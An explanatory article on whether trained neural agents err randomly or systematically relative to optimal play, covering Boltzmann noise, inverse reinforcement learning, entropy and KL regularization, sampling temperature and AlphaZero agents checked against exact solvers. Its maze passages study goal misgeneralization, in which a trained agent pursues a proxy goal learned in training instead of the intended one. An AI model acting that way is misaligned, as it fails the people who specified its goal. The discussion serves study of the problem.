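# How trained neural networks deviate from optimal behavior: random noise or systematic error

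## What counts as a deviation from optimal behavior, and why its shape matters

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Even after long training, the agent makes mistakes. These may be random, and rarer the more reward they lose, or they may be systematic, recurring whenever the agent meets the same kind of situation. The same question arises for language models that act in games or simulated worlds. The answer matters to anyone trying to infer an agent's unknown goal from its behavior.

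Suppose an agent in a maze reaches a junction where the right-hand corridor is the short way to the exit and the left-hand corridor is a detour with a coin just inside it. The agent turns left. This single turn is consistent with three explanations. It may be a random error, in which case the agent will probably turn right on the next run. The agent may turn left at this junction every time, although it finds the exit efficiently from everywhere else. Or it may be pursuing the coin.

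The same puzzle arises in real networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner instead of to the cheese.

### Values, gaps and regret

The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. A state is the situation the agent faces, here its square in the maze. An action is a move. A reward function assigns a number to each move, such as 10 points for reaching the exit and minus 1 for every step. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. From here on, "goal" means a reward function, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025).

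The action value Q\*(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out along with the other basic definitions:

Q\*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max_b Q\*(s′,b) ]

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. The maze example has no discount. Suppose the exit is four steps away by the right-hand corridor and six by the left. Turning right then has a value of 10 − 4 = 6, and turning left has a value of 10 − 6 = 4. An action's value gap is the best action's value minus its own, so the gap for turning left is 2. Suppose the short route also has a second junction, where the wrong turn leads through a one-way door and adds six steps. The value gap for that turn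 is 6. An optimal policy takes only actions whose value gap is zero.

Regret is the shortfall in expected total reward compared with an optimal policy. It equals the expected sum of the value gaps of the actions the agent takes, so it measures the total loss from mistakes but not how the mistakes are distributed. An agent that takes the detour on every run has a regret of 2, and so does an agent that always turns right at the first junction and mistakenly goes through the one-way door on one run in three. The two agents have the same regret but would need quite different explanations.

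### Temperature noise

A noise model is an assumption about how often an agent with a given goal takes each action, including the wrong ones. A crude one, ε-greedy choice, has the agent take the best action except for a fixed fraction of the time, when it picks at random; a ruinous mistake is then as likely as a trivial one. Temperature noise, which most of the literature calls Boltzmann rationality, ties the frequency of a mistake to its cost:

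π(a|s) = exp(βQ\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*(s,b))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the agent's choices depend on value. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behavior. With β = 1, the agent in the maze turns left at the first junction 12% of the time and takes the one-way door about once in 400 visits. With β = 3, those rates fall to one in 400 and roughly one in 66 million. Because β is the same in every state, an observer who has measured the slip rate at one junction can calculate it for every other. Temperature noise is therefore a stronger claim about behavior than the idea that agents are "a bit noisy".

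Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that multiplying all rewards by some factor and dividing β by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged, so a value of β is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. β also has no simple relation to a language model's sampling temperature, a setting chosen at run time that sharpens or flattens the network's output distribution. Temperature acts on the network's own scores for each output, which need not resemble Q\*.

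The formula comes from the psychology of human choice. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of choosing between two options should not depend on the other options available. It follows that each option has some desirability and that people choose it with probability proportional to that desirability. As *LESS is More* (2020) explains, making desirability an exponential function of reward gives the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Roboticists call this rule the Boltzmann model when the options are whole trajectories.

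Pitis shows why the exponential is hard to avoid. Suppose the odds of one action against another depend only on the difference d between their values, and write the odds as ψ(d). With three actions, the odds of the first against the second, times the odds of the second against the third, must equal the odds of the first against the third. If the two successive differences in value are d₁ and d₂, then ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, exp(βd).

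Luce's assumption is known to work poorly when some options are near-duplicates. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases, merely because there are ten of them.

The other main justification uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, consider a chooser who falls short of the best option by some average amount. Many distributions fit that description, and the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further assumptions, is temperature noise. The derivation maximizes −Σ p(a) log p(a) subject to the average shortfall, with β as the multiplier on that constraint and λ as the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative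 to zero gives −log p(a) − 1 + βQ\*(s,a) − λ = 0, hence p(a) ∝ exp(βQ\*(s,a)). A larger average shortfall means a smaller β. When the shortfall equals that of random choice, β is zero. For larger shortfalls, β is negative and the agent favors bad actions.

An observer who knows only the average shortfall has no grounds for assuming a more specific distribution than the exponential one, but that is no evidence that a trained network's errors follow the exponential form. The entropy argument gives a single β if the observer knows only one average pooled over all states, but a separate β for each junction if the observer knows the shortfall at each one. The argument therefore supports the exponential form better than it supports a single β for every state.

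Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, uses a similar formula. In its causal-entropy version, the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and a "soft" action value replaces Q\*. The soft value is higher for actions that lead to places where several options are nearly as good as the best one, so the agent favors routes where mistakes do little harm. Skalse and Abate report that most algorithms for inferring goals assume optimal behavior, temperature noise on Q\*, or causal-entropy behavior.

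The model is popular largely because it is convenient, since one number covers everything from random to perfect play. But it has well-known faults as a description of people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it leaves out the systematic ways in which humans depart from optimal choice, such as loss aversion and framing effects. Researchers have still applied it to neural networks. For instance, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* to infer what a language model values from its moves in a grid world.

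### How a noise model turns actions into evidence about goals

Goal inference means working out which goal best explains observed behavior, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is its main formal version. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in terms of probability: start with a prior belief about the possible reward functions and update it on the actions of an expert. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still use the same scheme, with temperature noise as the link between goal and action. In symbols,

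P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π_t exp(βQ\*_R(s_t,a_t)) / Σ_b exp(βQ\*_R(s_t,b))

where Q\*_R is the action value under the candidate goal R. The prior says how plausible the goal was beforehand. The product says how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal and erred in the assumed way.

Suppose the agent in the maze wants either the exit or the coin, where the coin is worth 10 points and each step again loses 1 point. For a coin-seeker, turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth 7, because after turning right it would have to come back. With β = 1, an exit-seeker turns left with probability 0.12 and a coin-seeker with probability 0.88, so each left turn multiplies the odds that the agent wants the coin by about 7.4. An observer who starts out 90% confident that the agent wants the exit drops to 55% after one left turn, to 14% after a second run with the same turn,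 and to 2% after a third.

If the observer instead believes that an agent of this type always goes wrong at this junction when it seeks the exit, three left turns have probability 1 under the exit goal and 0.68 under the coin goal. Confidence in the exit then rises slightly above the prior, to 93%. The behavior and the prior are the same in both cases, so the whole difference between 2% and 93% comes from the observer's assumption about mistakes. A wrong noise model can therefore lead an observer to the wrong goal.

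Much of the trouble comes from multiplying the probabilities of the expert's actions together. This assumes, as Bajgar and colleagues state openly, that the actions are independent of one another given the optimal action values. The assumption is reasonable for random slips but not for habits. Once an agent has turned left at a junction out of habit, it will almost certainly turn left there again, so the next left turn adds almost no new evidence. If an observer still multiplies the probabilities of three such turns, the same habit is counted three times.

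More data of the same kind doesn't always help, even when the noise model is right. Skalse and Abate stress that several reward functions can produce the same policy, so observing that policy in one environment can't distinguish them, however much data we collect.

### Other shapes that errors can take

A systematic error is a mistake that recurs in the same kind of state, so that repeating the trial does not average it away. Trained networks have several ways of acquiring them:

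- Training stops before every estimate is right, and an agent with a wrong estimate for a seldom-visited junction will act on it at each visit.
- A network with too little capacity may fail to distinguish two junctions and make the same move at both.
- A shortcut is a rule that paid off in training because it happened to agree with the goal, such as "head for the upper right".
- In unfamiliar situations, for example a maze with a kind of door that training never included, no reward has directly shaped the network's choices.

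An agent has state-dependent competence when its skill varies from state to state in a way that value gaps do not explain. It may handle plain corridors almost perfectly but blunder at one-way doors, where mistakes do the most harm. Such an agent can still err at random, with a β that varies by state. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) considers this kind of variation in humans, and describes the mismatch between the usual model and actual behavior as a bottleneck for robots that work with people.

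The cheese maze illustrates how mixed the evidence from a single network can be. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top right region in about 5,000 mazes. Each maze had a square where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing that it would choose the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time.

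That alone doesn't rule out temperature noise, since distances affect how much worse a wrong turn is. But one of the three was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and it helped predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues had allowed for the number of steps. The walls determine how many steps the agent needs to reach the cheese, so if its errors depended only on how much worse a wrong turn was, the straight-line distance should not matter. Part of the behavior is therefore systematic. The roughly 18% of choices that the statistical model predicted wrongly may be due to chance or to features of the mazes that the model left out.

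Mini and colleagues interpret the pattern as the network pursuing different goals depending on the context, rather than as error.

### Why the goal has to come first

That disagreement over words matters in practice because an action is a mistake only relative to a goal. The agent that walks past the cheese to the corner has a large regret if the goal is cheese and none if the goal is the corner. Training may not distinguish between these goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the two goals require different behavior in a small enough share of the training mazes, a policy that pursues the corner perfectly can count as nearly optimal for reaching the cheese.

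Behavior alone cannot show which of an agent's choices are errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a preference for simpler explanations does not let us distinguish an agent that pursues a goal sensibly from one that has the opposite goal and gets every choice wrong. Telling them apart requires an assumption from outside the data, about either the goal or the errors.

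This is why the best evidence about the shape of errors comes from tasks with a known reward and a computable optimal policy. Researchers can calculate how much reward each action loses relative to the optimal one, then check whether the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of that loss. The network may still have learned a different goal, as in the cheese maze.

Okcu and colleagues work in such a setting, a 9 × 9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal square. The grid has 142 valid states, and a planner supplies the optimal moves. Because the right moves are known, they can investigate why the model made a wrong one: it may have misjudged its state, preferred the wrong outcome, or failed to turn its judgment and preference into a suitable action. In three cases they describe, the model chose to move in a blocked direction, even though it correctly reported that the direction was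 blocked when queried separately. These cases are illustrative and don't show how common such errors are, but a noise model based only on the value of each move would treat them as ordinary random errors.

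## What theory predicts about the shape of errors

Temperature noise makes precise predictions, which is its main merit as a hypothesis. Divide the formula for one action's probability by the formula for another, and the sum over all actions cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β [Q\*(s,a) − Q\*(s,b)]

An experimenter can check five consequences of this equation:

1. The log-odds between two actions are proportional to the difference in their values. Doubling a value gap squares the odds against the mistake.
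2. The same β fits every state. The agent cannot be careful in corridors and careless at doors where a wrong move costs just as much.
3. Mistakes on repeated visits to a state are independent. An agent that has just gone wrong there is no more likely to go wrong next time.
4. Changes that preserve the values change nothing. Mirroring the maze, renaming the actions or repainting the walls leaves every error rate as it was.
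5. The modal action, the one the agent takes most often in a state, is always optimal.

These checks require different amounts of knowledge. Fitting β requires knowing the size of every value gap. Testing for independence requires no values, only a way to return the agent to the same state. The modal-action test requires knowing which action is best, but not by how much. It covers far more than temperature noise, because an agent passes it under any noise model that makes better actions more likely than worse ones, including one where β varies from state to state but stays positive.

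An agent can pass the modal-action test and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose β is 5 and a room has one good door and three bad doors, each worth 0.2 less. The agent takes the good door 1/(1 + 3e⁻¹) = 48% of the time and each bad door about 17% of the time. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation in language models, where the correct answer can be more probable than any single wrong answer even though the model usually gives a wrong one. The test therefore has to count each wrong action separately.

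### Two agents with the same error rate

Suppose a run through a maze passes 100 junctions once each, and each junction offers two ways to turn. The wrong turn loses 0.2 at fifty of them and 0.8 at the other fifty. An agent with temperature noise and β = 5 turns the wrong way 1/(1 + e¹) = 27% of the time at the 0.2 junctions and 1/(1 + e⁴) = 1.8% of the time at the 0.8 junctions. A second agent always turns the wrong way at 14 of the 0.8 junctions and never does at the other 86 junctions.

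| Observation | Temperature noise, β = 5 | Always wrong at 14 costly junctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes per run | 14.3 on average | 14 |
| Share of mistakes at costly junctions | 6% | 100% |
| Reward lost per run | 3.4 on average | 11.2 |
| Chance that a mistake recurs at the same junction on the next run | 25% | 100% |
| Junctions where the modal action is wrong | none | 14 |

The proportion of correct moves does not distinguish the two agents. If the experimenter knows the values, one run is enough, because the first agent makes a mistake at a high-stakes junction only about once per run. Without the values, the experimenter can repeat the run and check whether the same mistakes recur. The first agent has about one chance in 3,100 of erring in both runs at any particular high-stakes junction. But with fifty such junctions, the chance of this happening at one or more of them is 1.6%,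 so the experimenter should test a junction a few more times if the agent errs there in both runs.

A third agent might guess at random at 28 of the costly junctions and be perfect elsewhere. On average it also makes 14 mistakes per run and loses 11.2, so a single run can't distinguish it from the agent with 14 fixed mistakes. On a second run, only about half of its mistakes recur. Its errors are random, but no single β describes them, so independence and a common β need separate evidence.

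The fitted β does not by itself show that the model fits badly. With known values, the maximum-likelihood β is the one whose predicted loss equals the observed loss. For the agent with 14 fixed mistakes, that gives β ≈ 1.9. The fitted model predicts mistakes at 41% of the junctions where a mistake loses little, but the agent makes none there. At the junctions where a mistake loses a lot, it predicts 18%, and the true figure is 28%. In total it predicts 29 mistakes per run, about twice the real number. Comparing error rates separately for the two kinds of junction makes the misfit obvious.

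### When training rewards entropy

Some training methods aim at a policy that closely resembles temperature noise. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, for instance, uses the causal-entropy objective, with α as the weight on the entropy bonus. In a single state with action values Q(a), training maximizes

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

By the same steps as in the maximum-entropy argument for temperature noise, the solution is π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(Q(b)/α) over all actions b. So α plays the part of 1/β. Substituting this policy back into the objective gives a maximum of α log Z, and that is what the state is worth to an agent that collects the bonus. Earlier states inherit this figure through the Bellman equation:

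Q_soft(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′,b)/α) ]

The optimal policy is a softmax over Q_soft, so each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q_soft/α). Temperature noise applies the same function to Q\*. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a choice between a direct train and a route with several connections that is slightly faster if the traveler misses none of them. An optimal traveler takes the route with connections, but an entropy-seeking one may prefer the direct train.

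The difference can make the most likely action wrong. A state with m equally good options worth v has a soft value of v + α log m, which rises with the number of options. Suppose the good door in the four-door room is at the end of one corridor and the three bad doors, each worth 0.2 less, are at the end of another. With α = 0.2, which corresponds to β = 5, having three doors adds 0.2 × log 3 = 0.22 to the soft value of the worse corridor, slightly more than the 0.2 it loses. The agent now enters the worse corridor 52% of the time, compared with 27% under temperature noise on Q\*. If the bad doors were each worth 0.8 less, it would take 55 of them to make the worse corridor the more likely choice.

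In a deterministic maze without discounting, the soft policy is equivalent to choosing among complete routes with temperature noise. The most likely route is still the best one, even when the most likely first step is not the best first step. In that case, an experimenter who can only score single steps will record a systematic error that would not appear if whole routes were scored.

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, constructed a small task where the effect is severe. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, where the next number earns 1 if it lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 otherwise. Any other number leads to a bad state, where every choice earns −1. With α = 1, heading for the good state has a soft value of −0.603. Heading for the bad state has a higher soft value, −0.304, because the agent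 can vary its choice there without losing reward. With temperature noise on Q\* at β = 1, the agent would head for the good state 88% of the time, but under the exact soft policy it does so 43% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a general version for tasks with continuous actions. Adding suitable extra states can give the soft-optimal policy any distribution over actions in a chosen state, while the ordinary optimal policy stays the same. This mismatch comes from the objective, so more training doesn't remove it.

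Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated robots. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, did worse than proximal policy optimization without one at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. In one state where the vehicle was drifting off its track, the soft values were highest for steering further away, while values trained on the same data without the entropy term were highest for steering back. When the researchers made the algorithm use the plain values wherever the two sets strongly disagreed, performance on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks mostly recovered. That intervention is better evidence of the bonus's effect than the comparison of the two algorithms, which differ in many other ways. The bonus is not always harmful, and soft actor-critic did better on three other tasks.

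Other methods add the bonus to each update but don't count it as future reward. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) shows that, if every state and action has its own adjustable number, such training settles on a softmax over the policy's own action values rather than over Q\*. Those values account for the mistakes the policy will keep making. Suppose one route leads to a junction where the right turn earns 1 and the wrong turn 0.8. With β = 5, the agent averages 0.946 there. If a second route always earns 0.96, the agent takes it more often than the first, even though the first has the higher Q\*, so the most frequent action is again wrong by the standard of Q\*.

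### When training penalizes distance from a reference model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty limits how far the model can exploit faults in a learned reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains. The objective is

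maximize E[r(y)] − λ KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Here y is a complete answer, r(y) is its reward, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new model's distribution is from the reference model's. The Lagrangian derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) follows the same steps as the one for entropy. With μ as the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to one, the derivative is zero when r(y) − λ(log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + μ = 0, and so

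π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), every other policy scores below the optimal policy by exactly λ times its KL divergence from that policy, so the optimum is unique. As set out in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), −KL(π‖π_ref) equals the entropy of π plus the average of log π_ref. If the reference model is uniform over answers, the second term is constant and the penalty becomes an entropy bonus. Temperature noise over complete answers is therefore the special case with a uniform reference model.

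For any other reference model, the log-odds between two answers have an extra term:

log [π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/λ

When λ = 0.2 and a wrong answer earns 0.2 less reward than the right one, the error rate is 27% if the reference model favors neither answer. With the same reward gap, the error rate rises to 77% if the reference model favors the wrong answer by 9 to 1, and falls to 4% if it favors the right answer by 9 to 1. The most likely answer is wrong whenever the reference model's odds on the wrong answer exceed exp(gap/λ), which is 2.7 to 1 for a gap of 0.2 and 55 to 1 for a gap of 0.8.

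These errors are systematic, and someone who has both models can predict them. The fine-tuned model's log-odds minus the reference model's should be proportional to the reward gap, with the same constant, 1/λ, for every question. If they aren't, the fine-tuned model has not reached the optimum.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) draw out two further consequences in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. First, answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model, however small λ is. In mathematics or programming tasks, a checker often gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, so the mix of wrong answers at the optimum should match the reference model's. Second, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With λ = 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularization, a reward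 of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one multiplies the odds of being right by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴.

A factor that large would outweigh any ordinary bias in the reference model. If training reached the optimum, the model would almost never miss a question that the reference model had any real chance of answering correctly. Mistakes that remain after this training must therefore come from training that fell short of the optimum or from questions it never covered, rather than from the randomness that the formula allows.

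### Why trained networks miss these optima

The two formulas describe a policy that has been trained to convergence and can represent any distribution over actions in each state. Real training stops earlier, so the errors depend partly on how often each state came up in training, as well as on how large its value gaps are.

Suppose a network cannot tell two junctions apart. Turning left is better by 0.8 at the first, turning right is better by 0.2 at the second, and training visits both equally often. The best the network can do is follow the average, which favors left by 0.3. With α = 0.2 it turns left 82% of the time at both, so its error rate is 18% at the first junction and 82% at the second. A network that could tell them apart would have error rates of 1.8% and 27%. Limited capacity therefore raises the error rate at the second junction from 27% to 82%, and uneven data raises it further,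 to 97% if nine visits in ten are to the first junction.

Restricting the form of the policy can cause similar errors. In Zhang and colleagues' two-state task, soft actor-critic had to sample its numbers from a squashed Gaussian distribution. Hitting the target in the good state required a very narrow distribution, which had little entropy. This restriction increased the bad state's advantage in soft value from 0.3 to 1.2, and the trained agent went to the bad state almost every time.

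The reference model can also obstruct training if its actions vary too little, even when its average action is reasonable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment that varied the spread of reference policies whose average action achieved 60% of optimal performance. As the spread shrank toward zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

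Two recent papers explain why fine-tuned language models often become repetitive. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the goal of maximizing average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only works against that pressure. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes it to a gap in the penalty, which discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model but hardly discourages dropping good ones. A model can then settle on a few shortcuts that the reference model already contained. When one of those shortcuts is wrong for some type of question, the model will give nearly the same wrong answer each time.

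Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured how far training falls short of its target in a related setting. They trained language models to sharpen their own distributions, so that the probability of each complete answer would move toward a value proportional to the fourth power of its original probability. They then plotted the log-probabilities of possible next tokens after training against those before it and fitted a slope, where 1 means no sharpening. The slope ranged from 1.19 to 2.02, depending on one training setting. The size of the shortfall is hard to interpret, because a power of 4 for complete answers doesn't require a slope of exactly 4 for tokens. But the slope rose mostly on text that the model had written itself, so training had not produced the even sharpening that a single β for every state would require.

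### Why sampling temperature is not 1/β

A language model's sampling temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Setting T to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and as T approaches zero the model always picks its most likely token (*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, 2026). Temperature therefore divides the log-odds between tokens by T. If the network's log-odds were β times the differences in Q\*, changing T would be the same as changing β. Otherwise, lowering T sharpens whatever preferences the network has, including the mistaken ones.

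Suppose the fine-tuned model that was wrong 77% of the time gives its answer as a single token. At T = 0.5 it is wrong 92% of the time, and near T = 0 it is always wrong, whereas raising β would have made the mistake disappear. Lowering T removes errors in states where the modal action is right and makes them permanent in states where it is wrong. For a choice made in one token, the modal action is the same at every T, so the modal-action test gives the same result at any setting. A test of whether repeated choices are independent does depend on T. Near T = 0 every repetition gives the same result, so even an agent whose log-odds followed Q\* exactly would seem to have only fixed habits.

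When answers have several tokens, lowering the temperature can make even the most likely answer less likely. In an example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), a model gives 44% of its probability to the correct answer, "ab", and 28% each to "ba" and "bb". The first token is then "a" with probability 44% and "b" with probability 56%. Setting T to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 39% and 61%, so the model gives the correct answer less often. Near T = 0, it almost never does. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the complete answers would instead have raised the correct one to 56%.

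This happens because T adjusts each token's probability without regard to what follows it. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two ways of sharpening differ only by a per-token factor that reflects how likely the token's continuations are, and that they agree on the last token. So if an agent names its move in one token, T acts directly on the move. If the agent writes out its reasoning first, T acts on every token of the reasoning, and the effect on the move could go either way.

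AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a different kind of temperature setting. It explores possible continuations by Monte Carlo tree search and counts how often the search tried each move. It can then choose a move with probability proportional to its count raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), these counts approximate the solution of a regularized objective, with the network's initial guess, π₀, as the reference. According to *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024), the penalty that matches AlphaZero's rule is KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the KL(π‖π₀) used in language-model fine-tuning. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) notes that the counts match the solution exactly only as the number of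 simulations grows without limit.

Reversing the penalty changes the shape of the errors. Maximizing Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π₀‖π) requires Q(a) + λπ₀(a)/π(a) to equal the same number u for every move, and so

π(a) = λπ₀(a) / (u − Q(a))

A move's probability now falls roughly in inverse proportion to the value it loses, whereas under temperature noise it would fall exponentially. If the network's initial guess rates two moves equally, setting λ to 0.17 makes a mistake that loses 0.2 happen 27% of the time, as before. A mistake that loses 0.8 then happens 9.5% of the time, compared with 1.8% under temperature noise. An observer who assumed temperature noise would estimate β as 5 from the small mistakes and 2.8 from the large ones. Halving T doubles both estimates, so it doesn't bring them closer to agreement.

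## Game-playing agents compared with perfect play

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that AlphaZero, starting from the rules alone, lost none of 100 chess games to Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and eight of 100 shogi games to the program Elmo. Nobody has solved chess or shogi, so these results show that AlphaZero was stronger than its opponents but not how close it came to perfect play. Some other board games are small enough for a computer to find the best move in every position, so researchers can check an agent's choices against perfect play. Several groups have done this with copies of AlphaZero.

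### How AlphaZero learns and moves

A neural network guides AlphaZero's tree search. Given a position, its policy head assigns each legal move a prior probability, P(s,a). Its value head estimates the result for the player to move as a number v, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

Before each move the program runs a fixed number of simulations, between 25 and 800 in the studies of small games. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

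q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and q(s,a) is the average value it found afterwards. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which favors moves with a high prior and few visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search uses the value head's estimate, or the actual result if the game is over. After the last simulation, the program chooses a move based on the visit counts.

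To train the network, the program plays against itself and records each position, each move's share of the visits, π(a), and the final result, z. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log P(s,a)

In self-play training, the policy head learns to imitate the search, and the value head learns to predict the results of games between copies of the same fallible player. This can produce systematic errors. If the opponent always misses the refutation of a bad move, that move leads to wins, and training raises its estimated value.

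### What a solver counts as a mistake

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) explains that a finite two-player game with no chance and no hidden information always has an optimal strategy that plays the same move every time a given position occurs. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a common way to find this strategy, retrograde analysis, which starts from finished positions and works backward. In a game without draws, a position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost otherwise. Researchers have solved checkers and Nine Men's Morris, and chess programs use databases of solved endgames, called tablebases.

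*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares AlphaZero-style agents with exact solvers in two games. One is Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a seven-column grid and the first to line up four wins. The agents chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time (1,700 of 2,165 moves), but they made at least one mistake in each of their 60 games, on average by the second move. In positions reached by random legal moves, the agents were right in only 33 of 56 cases.

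The solver scores faster wins and slower losses higher, and Kong and colleagues count every move below the top score as a mistake. AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game, so some of the 21.5% of moves counted as mistakes are as good as the best move under that reward.

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the upper-left corner loses. The solver assigns each position a Grundy number, the smallest non-negative integer not assigned to any position one move away. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its number is zero, so a correct move is one that leads to a position numbered zero. In a lost position every move loses, so the solver marks none of them as correct.

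When a winning move was available, the agents chose one 60.9% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board. They got the first move wrong in all 60 games on each board. Each agent's most frequent opening move was therefore a losing one, so it failed the modal-action test in the position where every training game had started. The 60 games come from only three training runs, so the failures are not independent and reflect the habits of a few agents.

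Sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards had no mistakes. The moves in those games follow a simple rule: take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two equal arms, then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Adding a column breaks the symmetry, and mathematicians have no comparably simple description of the winning strategy for rectangular boards in general.

Kong and colleagues trained their agents lightly, on about 7,000 self-play games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, used 7.5 million games for Connect Four and described their agents as converging on an optimal strategy. The 78.5% figure shows how an agent can play well on most moves and still prefer a wrong move in the opening position, but given the light training, it is not an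 estimate of the best that AlphaZero can do.

Some self-play results also trained the value head toward the wrong answer. Of 814 Connect Four positions that were lost for one player under perfect play, that player still won 117 (14.4%) because the opponent failed to take advantage.

### Training signal, coverage and capacity

Kong and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that penalized the policy head for putting probability on moves the solver had marked as wrong. They did not change the network, the search or the targets for the value head.

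| Game | Training | Optimal moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Optimal moves in sampled positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | With solver labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
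| Chomp 10×11 | With solver labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

On the 10×11 board, the same type of network went from getting every opening wrong to playing 60 perfect games. It was evidently large enough to represent winning play in those lines of play, so the original mistakes came from self-play training. Giving the network the last three board positions instead of one, without solver labels, did not help.

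On the 10×11 board, the agents with solver labels played full games perfectly but made six mistakes in 35 sampled positions. With so few positions, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 92%. Kong and colleagues suggest that agents which always play correctly from the start become unreliable in positions that correct play never reaches. The 9×10 results fit this explanation less well, because the agents were right in all 34 sampled positions but made mistakes in 26 of 60 full games. One possible reason is that random Chomp moves remove large blocks of squares, so many sampled positions may be small and easy.

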